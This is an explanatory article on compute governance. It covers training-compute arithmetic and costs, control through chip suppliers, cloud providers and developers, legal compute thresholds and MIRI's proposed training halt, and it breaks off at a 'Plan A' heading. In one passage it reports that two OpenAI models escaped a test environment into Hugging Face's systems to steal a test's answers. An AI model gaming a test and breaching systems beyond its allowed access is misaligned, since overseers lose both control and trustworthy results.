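# Controlling access to AI training clusters as a way to enforce safety limits

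## What a frontier training run needs and where it can be controlled

Compute governance is the regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) through the computing power used to develop it. A company that wants to build one of the most capable AI systems has to run thousands of specialised processors together for weeks or months, and few organisations own or can rent that many. Some researchers, companies and governments therefore want to use control over the processors to enforce safety rules, for instance by requiring safety tests as a condition of running a very large computation, or by limiting its size. Others argue that computing power is a poor indicator of danger, or that controlling it would give governments too much authority over an ordinary industrial input.

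*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) sets out the basic case for focusing on hardware. Data, algorithms and finished models are files that anyone who holds them can copy, whereas chips are physical objects. An inspector can find a large installation of chips, a seller can refuse a buyer, an engineer can calculate how much work a given number of chips can do, and only a handful of firms can make them. Sastry and colleagues disagreed among themselves about which policies, if any, should follow from this.

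### Chips and the stages of training

"Compute" means computing power, either as an amount of calculation or as a stock of chips. The unit of calculation is the FLOP (floating-point operation), a single addition or multiplication. AI chips do enormous numbers of these at once. Many are GPUs (graphics processing units), which engineers first built to draw images. Researchers began using them to train neural networks at scale around 2010 to 2012. Google makes its own kind of AI chip, the TPU. Nvidia's H100 dates from 2022 and newer chips are faster, but it is still the common standard for comparison, and analysts convert mixed stocks of chips into "H100-equivalents". An H100 can do just under 10^15 FLOP per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training.

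A modern AI model is a neural network, which amounts to a very long list of numbers, called parameters, that are set during training. In the first stage of training, pretraining, the network repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text. After each batch, the training software adjusts the parameters to make the right tokens more likely. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the software adjusts the parameters to make whatever led to high scores more likely. Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that in this second stage models learn, among other things, to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful and harmless assistants.

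Inference is running a finished model, whether for customers or for the company's own staff. It overlaps with training, because a model in reinforcement learning spends much of its time generating attempts, which is the same kind of computation. This overlap mattered little a few years ago, when European legislators were drafting the EU's AI Act, because pretraining then took 90 to 99% of all training compute, according to the research group Epoch AI. Reinforcement learning and other later stages have become more important since.

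### The arithmetic of a large run

The compute needed for a pretraining run can be estimated as C = 6ND, where C is the total compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes two, a multiplication and an addition. Correcting the parameters takes about four more, because the software has to trace the error back through the network and work out each parameter's contribution to it. The formula omits some smaller terms. In "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only part of the network for each token, N counts only the parameters in use.

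A developer can divide a compute budget between a bigger model and more data in different ways. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, found that about 20 tokens per parameter gave the best model for a fixed amount of compute. With D = 20N, the rule C = 6ND becomes C = 120N². A run of 10^26 FLOP, a threshold in some laws, would then train a model of about 0.9 trillion parameters on 18 trillion tokens. Developers often go well past 20 tokens per parameter because a smaller model is cheaper to run afterwards. At 100 tokens per parameter, the same compute would train a model of about 0.4 trillion parameters on 41 trillion tokens.

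To turn FLOP into money, Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use this formula:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful arithmetic. It is always well below 100%, because chips wait for data and for each other. An H100 with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second and 40% utilisation delivers 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second, so 10^26 FLOP takes 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours. That would take one chip about 7,900 years or about 29,000 chips 100 days, and would cost about $140 million at $2 per chip-hour. Each tenfold reduction in FLOP divides the cost and the number of chips needed for a 100-day run by ten. Parameters and training tokens each fall by a factor of only about 3.2, because FLOP is proportional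 to their product.

| Training run (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | H100-hours | H100s for 100 days | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 0.9 trillion | 18 trillion | 69 million | 29,000 | $140 million |
| 10^25 | 0.3 trillion | 6 trillion | 6.9 million | 2,900 | $14 million |
| 10^24 | 90 billion | 1.8 trillion | 690,000 | 290 | $1.4 million |
| 10^23 | 30 billion | 0.6 trillion | 69,000 | 29 | $140,000 |

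Two dollars an hour is now too low an estimate for renting an H100. One-year contracts bottomed out at $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and had reached $2.35 by March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. For cloud rentals, *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) cites an index from the trading platform Ornn that rose from $2.69 to $3.28 in the month to 7 September 2026, apparently because buyers who could not get newer chips rented older ones instead. In mid-October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported $2.74 for completed rentals and a median advertised price of $3.53. A run of 10^26 FLOP would therefore have cost about $190 million at the October transaction price and $245 million at the advertised one. Using newer chips would not change the cost much. Ornn's September price for Nvidia's B200 was $6.75,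 about double the H100's, and the B200 does a little more than double the arithmetic.

The assumed 40% utilization affects the cost estimate as much as the rental price does. Denain and Wu assume 5 to 20% for reinforcement learning, because generating attempts keeps a chip's arithmetic units less busy than pretraining does. At 10%, the same 10^26 FLOP would take 278 million chip-hours, four times as many as at 40%. Two runs with equal FLOP can therefore differ widely in how many chips they occupy and for how long.

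Anthropic says that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with no more than 10^26 operations. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post, the company clarified that this count includes reinforcement learning. Anthropic's largest models may still have used more.

### Why the chips sit together

Training favours chips with very fast links between them, although in principle the 29,000 chips could be anywhere. If each parameter takes two bytes, a model of 0.9 trillion parameters fills about 1.8 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding the model takes 23 of them, and training it takes several times more. Engineers therefore split the model across a group of chips, then set up many such groups, each with its own copy of the model and its own portion of the data. Chips within a group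 constantly exchange intermediate results. After every batch, all the groups have to combine their corrections before the next batch can start.

If each batch holds 20 million tokens, a run of 18 trillion tokens takes about 900,000 updates. To finish in 100 days, the cluster has to complete an update roughly every ten seconds, each time merging corrections to 0.9 trillion numbers. On slow links, the chips would sit idle for most of that time while the developer kept paying for them. Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, gives some idea of the effect. It has the same peak speed but weaker memory and links, so Denain and Wu make an informed assumption that its utilisation in pretraining is only 15 to 35%, lower than they would assume for an H100.

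Reinforcement learning is easier to distribute, because separate groups of chips can generate attempts independently and exchange data less often. Sastry and colleagues define a cluster as any amount of compute that works as a single system, even across several sites, but they say operators usually concentrate AI clusters in large data centres to limit communication overhead. Such a site is hard to overlook because it uses so much power. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so 29,000 of them need about 20 megawatts, not counting the rest of the servers or the cooling. That many chips would still be a small part of the world's stock, which Epoch AI estimates at about 20 million H100-equivalents.

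### The final run and the rest of the bill

The cost of 10^26 FLOP covers one successful training run by people who already know what to do. A developer's R&D compute also includes small-scale experiments, generating synthetic training data, tests of ideas that fail, and models that are never released. Denain and Wu estimate that the final runs behind released models took 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024, about $500 million out of $5 billion. For MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers whose stock-market filings disclosed their spending, the shares were 22.6% and 12.3%.

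The sample is only three companies, and the estimates have wide error bars. Without one family of video models, for example, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%. The figures also measure dollars rather than FLOP. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so the final run's share of FLOP is probably somewhat higher. Still, companies of very different sizes in two countries all spent most of their R&D compute on something other than the final run.

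The compute used for final training can fall while the total compute used for development rises. OpenAI used less compute for the final training of GPT-5 than for that of its predecessor, GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop when experiments are included. OpenAI's spending on R&D compute was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

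*Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) puts the company's compute bill for the first half of 2026 at $8.9 billion, less than a third of which went on serving customers. At the October rental price, a run of 10^26 FLOP would come to about 2% of that bill. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) puts its compute and infrastructure costs at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter alone, against $433 million for the whole of 2023. None of these sums include the salaries of the people who design the runs.

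A limit on the size of single training runs does not cover most of a developer's research compute. A competitor who learns what worked from publications, rumour or the leading models' outputs can also skip much of the exploration and pay for little more than the final training run.

### Four places to apply control

Regulators could enforce a rule about training at four points: the supply of chips, the operator of the cluster, the developer, and the finished model once people use it.

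Very few firms handle chips before they reach a data centre, so a regulator at this stage would have only those firms to deal with. It could learn who holds how many chips from sales records or from the international chip registry that Sastry and colleagues describe, and it could block sales, as the United States already does with export controls. But it could not learn what buyers do with the chips, since the same 29,000 H100s can train a new model or answer customers' questions with an old one. Blocking sales also does nothing about chips already in place. Sastry and colleagues list some controls that would apply after the sale: a physical limit on how fast chips can communicate with each other, which would leave them useful singly but poor for large runs; hardware that an authority could restrict remotely; and a lock that requires several parties' consent before a risky run can start.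 They caution that some ideas in this field still need fundamental research.

The cluster's operator is often a compute provider, a cloud company that rents out chips. It knows who the customer is, how many chips they use, for how long and how much power the chips draw, so it can calculate the most compute a run could have used. At full speed, 29,000 H100s could do 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, so a provider that rented out that many for that long can rule out a run of 10^27 FLOP. It cannot easily tell 10^26 FLOP of training from 100 days of inference without inspecting the workload, which customers have commercial reasons to keep private. A provider can stop a run faster than anyone else outside the developer, because it can refuse the order or cut off a job partway through. This works less well when a customer splits its order among several providers, and hardly at all when the developer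 owns the data centre, since the operator and the developer are then the same company.

Only the developer's staff know which job is a pretraining run, what data went into it and how the half-trained model performs, and they can stop it for reasons that an outsider counting chips couldn't see. But the developer is also the party being regulated, so proposals for control at the developer level tend to involve auditors. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) would give third-party auditors extensive access inside AI companies to check how they divide their compute. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) would have each company log every workload with its chip-hours and its type, such as R&D, inference for customers, inference for staff, or monitoring.

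Some disclosure has begun without any law requiring it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports three measures, one of which is compute allocation, and the company plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures from inside the company. It estimated that safety work took about 6% of its AI research compute over eight days in July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). So far, this is the company's estimate of its own conduct.

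Governments used the fourth point, the deployed model, in the summer of 2026. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials found similar capabilities in it. At this stage, evaluators can test what a model does instead of guessing from its size, and the developer can monitor how customers use it and cut off their access. But the model has already been trained, so the developer can keep using it internally, and nobody can recall copies that others have downloaded or stolen. In July 2026, two OpenAI models, one of them an unreleased research system, broke out of an internal test environment and into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI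 models, to steal the answers to a test they were taking. A restriction on releases would not have applied to the unreleased model.

### The July 2026 open letter

OpenAI disclosed that breach on 21 July 2026, and a week later employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,224 signatures when thezvi reprinted it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the*, and 1,324 by 2 August (Willison, 2026). The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They wrote that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately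 pace" frontier development, because they believed no company or country would slow down alone, but they did not ask for a slowdown itself. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Anthropic had already called in June for a globally coordinated pause mechanism and disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of its internal code. The letter does not mention chips or compute, but eight days after it appeared, Lifland and colleagues published tentative proposals for carrying it out in the United States. One of the first was a legal minimum, perhaps 70%, for the share of its compute that a developer must spend on serving outside customers.

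## The case for attaching safety conditions to large training runs

Lifland and colleagues want to regulate how a company divides its compute. An older, narrower proposal would leave that to the company but require anyone planning a very large training run to meet certain safety conditions first. Whoever controls the cluster would withhold the chips until they did. Most of the reasoning for this proposal comes from Sastry and colleagues, who describe conditional access as one of a dozen possible policies.

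### Why regulators would act before a model exists

Regulators in most industries deal with finished products. For example, they ban the sale of cars that fail crash tests. Courts can also make manufacturers pay for injuries. Sastry and colleagues expect AI regulation to include similar rules, but they doubt that such rules could prevent the most severe harms. Copies of a model are hard to track. Training may take tens of thousands of chips, but running one copy takes perhaps a few dozen, so once a model is stolen or published, a regulator would have to search an enormous number of computers for it. Even a small deployment can cause great harm. If a single user gets a working pathogen design from a model, the design can spread without any further use of the model. A model can also do damage while only its developer's staff have access to it, as the unreleased OpenAI system did in the Hugging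 Face breach.

If regulators have to act during development, they need an important input that they can observe and withhold. For the most capable models, compute has mattered a great deal. The compute behind notable AI systems doubled about every six months from 2010 to 2023, growing some 350 million times, while the price of a given amount of computation halved only every two years or a little longer. Developers made up the difference by buying far more chips. They had good reason to, because research on "scaling laws" had found that a language model's error in predicting the next token falls smoothly as compute, parameters and data increase. That error is an average, however, so developers cannot use it to predict which particular abilities will appear.

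Sastry and colleagues compare compute with data, algorithms and skilled people on four properties: how easily an outsider can detect the input, measure it and keep someone from using it, and how concentrated its supply is. They rate compute "high" on all four and no other input "high" on any.

The clearest difference between compute and algorithms is that access to compute is easier to control. A chip that is busy with one customer's work is unavailable to everyone else, and its owner can disconnect any user. Two people can use the same published algorithm at once, and neither can stop the other. The US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. Compute is also much easier to measure than skill, since there is no unit like the FLOP for a research team's talent. Finally, few companies control the supply of advanced chips. The Dutch company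 ASML makes all the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of those chips.

These ratings are judgements, and some are debatable. The leading developers now guard their best algorithms closely, so "low" excludability seems too pessimistic for those. But this secrecy is of little use to a regulator, who would need some way to keep the algorithms from the developers themselves.

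### Visibility, allocation and enforcement

Sastry and colleagues see three uses for control over compute, the first of which is visibility. A law that requires safety measures for large training runs does nothing if nobody outside the company knows about the run, so cloud companies and developers could report large runs to a regulator. Visibility might also reduce rivalry between states. In the Cold War, mistaken estimates of Soviet missile numbers created political pressure in the United States to build more missiles, and governments could make the same mistake about each other's AI projects. However, a regulator holding detailed reports from every leading developer would be an attractive target for spies.

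Allocation means deciding who gets compute. Governments already subsidise compute for academic researchers, and they could give priority to defensive work, such as AI that finds and repairs software flaws before attackers use them. They could also restrict the total supply to slow the whole field. Sastry and colleagues call allocation a blunt tool, because officials have to guess in advance which users will behave well.

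Enforcement can respond to what users do. Several ideas for doing this rely on modified chips and are still speculative. The most practical one needs no new hardware. A cloud company makes access to large amounts of compute conditional on safety rules and cuts off customers who break them. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, point out that this has an advantage over export controls because rented computing power stays in the provider's building and the provider can shut it off at any time.

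### How conditional access would work

No government has adopted the full scheme. The version below combines proposals from Sastry and colleagues, Egan and Heim, and *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), which examines how compute providers could act as intermediaries between regulators and developers. Suppose a developer wants to rent the 29,000 H100s needed for a 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP.

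The provider first establishes who the customer is, using a "know-your-customer" check like those banks carry out to prevent money laundering. Egan and Heim would have the provider collect the company's registration documents, the names of its directors and the identity of its beneficial owners, meaning anyone who holds at least 25% of the company or exercises substantial control over it. The provider would compare these with official registries and with lists such as the US Entity List, which names foreign organisations that American firms may not supply with certain goods without a licence. It would tell the government about customers that fit a high-risk profile, for example because the source of their money is unclear or because they want far more compute than a leading model normally takes. The government would write the profile and set the threshold at which the checks begin. The provider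 would also check smaller customers if their purchases gradually approached that threshold.

The developer then declares whether it will train a model or run an existing one, and how much compute the job needs. It also notifies the government, and the provider can require proof of this before giving it access to any chips. A developer that wants to train several small models must also declare that, because together they could use as much compute as one large run.

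The developer then shows that it meets the safety conditions. Egan and Heim mention cybersecurity standards and safe development practices, while Heim and colleagues mention developer licences and a risk assessment of the planned training. Evidence from evaluations is harder to supply, because evaluations test what a model can do and the model does not exist before the run. The developer could submit results for its previous model or for small trial versions, along with a plan to pause at set points and test the partly trained model. A regulator deciding whether to permit training would therefore have to accept weaker evidence than it could demand before permitting release.

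Sastry and colleagues do not want the cloud provider to decide whether the evidence is good enough, because it earns money by approving training runs. They would have a regulator set the rules for that decision and the provider carry it out. Heim and colleagues suggest that in the United States the regulator could be a new authority within the Department of Commerce, which already handles export controls on chips. The provider could still apply stricter terms of its own.

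Once the run starts, the provider estimates actual use from the number of chips and the rental period, which Heim and colleagues call "compute accounting", and compares the estimate with the declaration. The cluster in the example performs about 10^24 useful FLOP a day, so it should finish in 100 days, and the customer would have to explain a request for another 50 days. Providers can refine the estimate with power readings, counters on the chips and the volume of data moving between machines, some of which also help distinguish training from inference. But a provider cannot confirm which data went into a model, or whether the developer ran a promised evaluation, without looking at the customer's code and data. Heim and colleagues consider such inspection unacceptable and hope that security features in newer chips will eventually let customers prove these things without revealing anything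 else.

If the run exceeds its approved size, or the developer appears on a restricted list, the provider can reduce the number of chips, pause the job or close the account. Developers regularly save copies of a half-trained model, so a paused run can resume from the latest one. But at October's rental price of $2.74 an hour each, 29,000 idle H100s cost about $1.9 million a day, which is a good reason to include the appeal process that Heim and colleagues recommend.

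Cloud companies already have most of the tools needed to enforce safety conditions, since they meter their customers and disconnect the ones who don't pay. But when Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024, the US government had no explicit authority to make a provider halt a training run on safety grounds, whether the customer was foreign or American. It could collect information from companies under the Defense Production Act, a law about industrial readiness, and restrict dealings with foreigners under emergency powers.

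### Where customer checks fall short

American banks have to report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day, and some customers try to avoid this by splitting their deposits, a practice known as structuring. An AI developer could avoid a compute threshold in the same way. If it divided the 10^26 FLOP run equally among four cloud companies, each would see only 2.5 × 10^25, below a threshold of 10^26. It could also train for a while with one provider and then move the partly trained model to another. Heim and colleagues suggest monitoring how fast a customer uses compute as well as the total. Egan and Heim want providers to share information about large customers, though they warn that US antitrust law may restrict this.

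Banks also largely ignored their reporting duties for more than a decade because regulators did not enforce them. Compliance rose sharply only after the Bank of Boston had to pay a $500,000 penalty in 1985. By 2022, according to an industry estimate that Egan and Heim cite, American financial institutions were spending $40.7 billion a year on compliance with rules against financial crime. A scheme for compute should cost far less because it would cover only a handful of providers and their largest customers.

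Splitting a run is a problem only when the developer rents its computing power. Google trains its models in its own data centres, and other leading developers have close financial ties to the companies that supply their chips. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, for example, and Amazon in Anthropic. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that such arrangements give both sides unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports. They would apply the same rules to a company's internal use and add outside inspections, whistleblower protections and perhaps a licence for operating large clusters. The case for using providers as intermediaries is seriously weakened because several of the companies most likely to train a dangerous model have such ties or own their clusters.

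### The American cloud-customer rule of 2024

The US government got as far as proposing the first step on 29 January 2024, when the Department of Commerce published a draft rule for American cloud companies and their foreign resellers. BIS, the department's export-control bureau, said these companies would have to run "Customer Identification Programs", similar to existing checks in other industries. They would also have to report any foreign customer who trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks.

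Unlike the scheme described above, the draft required identity checks on every foreign customer, even those renting a single ordinary server, and did not cover American customers. Critics worried that the checks would harm privacy and competitiveness, and doubted they would do much against hackers. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, commented that the department needed a compute threshold to define a "large" model. It also warned that malicious customers could use foreign providers if the rule covered only American ones.

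The rule then stalled. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, lists it as neither enacted nor finalised, based on a copy from March 2025. By then President Trump had repealed the executive order behind the reports on AI training. The identity checks were based on a separate order on malicious cyber activity, which Trump had signed in January 2021 and which the repeal left in place.

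### Thresholds already in law

Governments have made more progress with compute thresholds than with controlling access to clusters. The first important threshold was in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. A developer training a model with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations had to tell the government about the run, describe how it protected the model from theft and share the results of its safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23. The order left further technical definitions to the Department of Commerce.

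It also required companies to report any cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic. The 29,000-chip cluster in the earlier example would have fallen far below this threshold, even though it could complete a reportable training run in 100 days. The government would have learned of the run only if the developer reported it.

The European Union set its threshold ten times lower. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. It must also evaluate the model, try to provoke harmful behaviour, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The developer can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk despite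 exceeding the threshold, and the Commission can apply the label to models below it. The FLOP count is cumulative and includes pretraining, later fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. The Commission's guidelines let developers estimate it either from chip use or from the number of model parameters (N) and training tokens (D), with formulas like C = 6ND.

California's SB 53 again set the threshold at 10^26 operations, counting the original training run together with later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes. Anyone who trains such a model has to publish a report about it before release and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue also have to publish a safety framework and follow it. The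 law leaves most of the framework's content to the developer, so a company can limit its obligations by making fewer commitments.

New York's RAISE Act is similar. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) describes the same 10^26 threshold and $500 million revenue cutoff, but a shorter, 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The state opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, and large developers must register by 1 January 2027, when the law takes effect. The public will not be able to obtain the incident reports through the state's public records law.

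| Measure | Threshold (operations) | Maximum penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26, or 10^23 for biological data | None of its own; the Defense Production Act allows $10,000 and a year in prison for wilful refusal to report | Repealed January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
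| California SB 53 | 10^26 | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | In force from January 2027 |

Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) is the source for the New York penalties and reports that an Illinois law, SB 315, also starts in 2027. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the three states' laws as measures on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

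None of these laws makes access to chips conditional on anything, so a developer could ignore all of them and still rent a cluster. Cloud companies do not have to ask whether their customers have complied. The Commission can have a model restricted or withdrawn from the European market, which is the closest thing to a power to stop one, but by then the training is over. The American fines are also small for companies of this size. California's maximum for one violation is about half a per cent of the $190 million that a run of 10^26 FLOP would have cost at October's rental price. The European fine could be large enough to hurt, reaching $300 million for a company with $10 billion in turnover.

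New York is still building the capacity to enforce its RAISE Act. Its AI oversight office made its first full-time hire in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Governor Kathy Hochul said at the time that the state could also require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch", which would go well beyond reporting requirements. In November, the state's attorney general announced a separate unit to enforce the act (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*).

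### How many models the thresholds will cover

A fixed threshold covers more models every year as developers spend more on training. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) estimates how many models will exceed the European threshold of 10^25 and how many will exceed the 10^26 threshold in the AI Diffusion Framework. The Biden administration issued this set of export rules in its last days, and the Trump administration abandoned it in May 2025. The 10^26 forecast also applies to the state laws, which use the same threshold.

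The researchers first projected the total compute the world would use for AI. An earlier forecast put its growth at 3.4-fold a year, while the historical trend in training compute suggested 6.3-fold. They gave the first figure three times the weight of the second, which produced an estimate of about 4.1-fold. They then assumed 40% of this compute would go into training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They divided the training compute among models using Epoch AI's data for 2017 to 2023. In a typical year, models within a factor of ten of the largest took about 90% of the total, and those in the next factor of ten took about 9%. The share of the largest single run has varied a lot, so they let it range mostly between 5% and 50% and ran the simulation 1,000 times.

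| By the end of | Models above 10^25 FLOP: median (90% interval) | Models above 10^26 FLOP: median (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

Kumar and Manning tested the model on the years 2020 to 2023, and the true counts all fell within its 90% intervals. They regard this as considerable evidence for the forecast, but it seems weaker because they had fitted the model to data that included those years, and some of the intervals were very wide. The interval for 2023, for example, ran from 36 to 128 models above 10^23 FLOP.

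Actual counts are more informative, though there are few of them. Epoch AI had found 24 models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024 and about 30 by April 2025. At that rate, there would have been about 45 by the end of the year, which matches the median forecast. Only two models had passed 10^26 FLOP by April 2025, while the forecast was seven by December. Anthropic has said that most of its 2026 models took no more than 10^26 operations, which suggests that the number of models above that threshold may be growing more slowly than forecast, although this is evidence from only one company.

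A regulator's workload may also differ from what the forecast suggests. Some of the models will never be on sale in Europe, and the AI Act may not apply to image and video generators. On the other hand, a company that substantially modifies someone else's model may acquire duties of its own. The database covers only notable models, such as expensive or widely used ones, so the forecast probably misses some smaller models.

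As an alternative, Kumar and Manning consider a relative threshold that would cover only new models within a factor of ten of the largest one so far. Under this threshold, the median forecast for the number of covered models would stay at 14 to 16 a year through 2028. That would be easier to administer, but it would exempt some models only because someone else had trained a much larger one, which does not make the exempted models safer. Whether a relative threshold makes sense depends on whether the danger comes from a model's absolute capabilities or from its lead over other models.

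### What crossing a threshold means

Kumar and Manning describe a compute threshold as an "initial filter" that picks out models for closer examination, a phrase they take from an earlier paper by Heim and Leonie Koessler. Supporters of thresholds do not claim that FLOP measures danger, and a large model may prove harmless when tested. Small models may also be dangerous, particularly if they specialise in something like biology, and Sastry and colleagues say that other policies will have to deal with those. Egan and Heim rejected a threshold low enough to catch every worrying model because it would burden many harmless developers and collect more information than anyone could use.

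Compute is attractive as a filter mainly because developers know roughly how much they will use before a run starts, and providers can track the total from day to day. Most capability tests can't be run until there is a model. The right threshold will change, however. Better algorithms let developers do more with the same compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold, as Anthropic has proposed. Better defences against misuse would justify raising it. Heim and colleagues would add other criteria, including the kind of data used in training, how widely a developer deploys the model and how much the model can do without human supervision.

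## The case for capping compute to slow AI development

A developer that meets its duties under the European and American laws can train a model of any size. Two research nonprofits, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the AI Futures Project, think this could end in human extinction. Both expect AI companies to build superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people at every cognitive task, before anyone knows how to control it. If they are right, a model could pass every safety test its developer can think of and still be too dangerous to build. They therefore want to limit compute itself, to slow or stop AI progress while researchers work on how to control superintelligence.

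MIRI would ban large training runs worldwide, perhaps for decades. The AI Futures Project would let companies continue at a controlled pace, and its most recent proposals limit the share of a company's compute that goes into making AI more capable.

### MIRI's proposed halt

A draft treaty from 2023, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), already called for a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development and borrowed principles from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. MIRI's version came two years later in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It would have the United States and China lead a coalition that eventually takes in nearly every country, with these limits:

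| Activity | Size | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Fine-tuning and other later training, including any further training of older models | Above 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Training | 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Training | Below 10^22 FLOP | No oversight |
| Owning a cluster | Above 16 H100-equivalents | Must be on a register and in a monitored facility |

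A developer planning a run in the monitored range would have to show the coalition's technical body all its training code and data. Inspectors from the United States and China would be at the site, and either group could refuse permission. The developer could use only methods on an approved list, and the technical body could pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities. The technical body could also make exceptions for things like medical technology and self-driving cars, even above 10^24 FLOP. Companies could keep running their existing models.

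These limits are very low. The ban starts at a hundredth of the compute that triggers reporting duties in California and a tenth of the European threshold. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from the end of 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so it would have been illegal. At $2 per chip-hour, a run at the limit costs about $1.4 million, so the ban would affect many small companies as well as large ones.

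Scher and colleagues give several reasons for a low compute limit. They would rather limit capabilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training, and they consider a limit that is too high much worse than one that is too low. Better algorithms also keep reducing the compute needed for a given capability, by a factor of about three a year on past trends. At that rate, in a little over four years, a developer could use 10^24 FLOP to train a model as capable as one that takes 10^26 today. A low limit leaves some room for these improvements.

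The limit on unregistered clusters follows from the limits on training. Sixteen H100s running at 50% utilisation in 8-bit arithmetic, which is faster than the usual 16-bit, would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week and 10^24 in two years. Someone with an unregistered cluster could therefore do small experiments but would take a long time to break the main ban. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hardly any private individuals would have to register. A lower limit would be safer but even harder to enforce.

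Even these limits would fail eventually if algorithms kept improving, because ordinary consumer computers would become powerful enough to train dangerous models. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, equal to roughly two years of normal progress. They therefore also want to ban research into more capable general AI. They admit that banning research is normally a bad idea, and they hope the ban can be narrow, since they think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute.

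This research ban looks harder to maintain now than it did in November 2025. Scher and colleagues warned that governments would have to halt AI development before AI could automate much of it, because otherwise they would also need to control inference, with more invasive measures. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's internal code. If a halt left such models running, anyone who wanted to break the ban would have a great deal of skilled help.

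Scher and colleagues also list the drawbacks of their plan. The world would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, industry and financial markets would suffer, and governments could abuse the monitoring. They consider the plan worth it because even a 10% chance of extinction would be intolerable in any other field. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 38% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, at 10% or more, assuming that AI comes to outperform people at every task. So a risk of that size is not a fringe estimate, although this doesn't show how much a halt would reduce it.

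### Plan A

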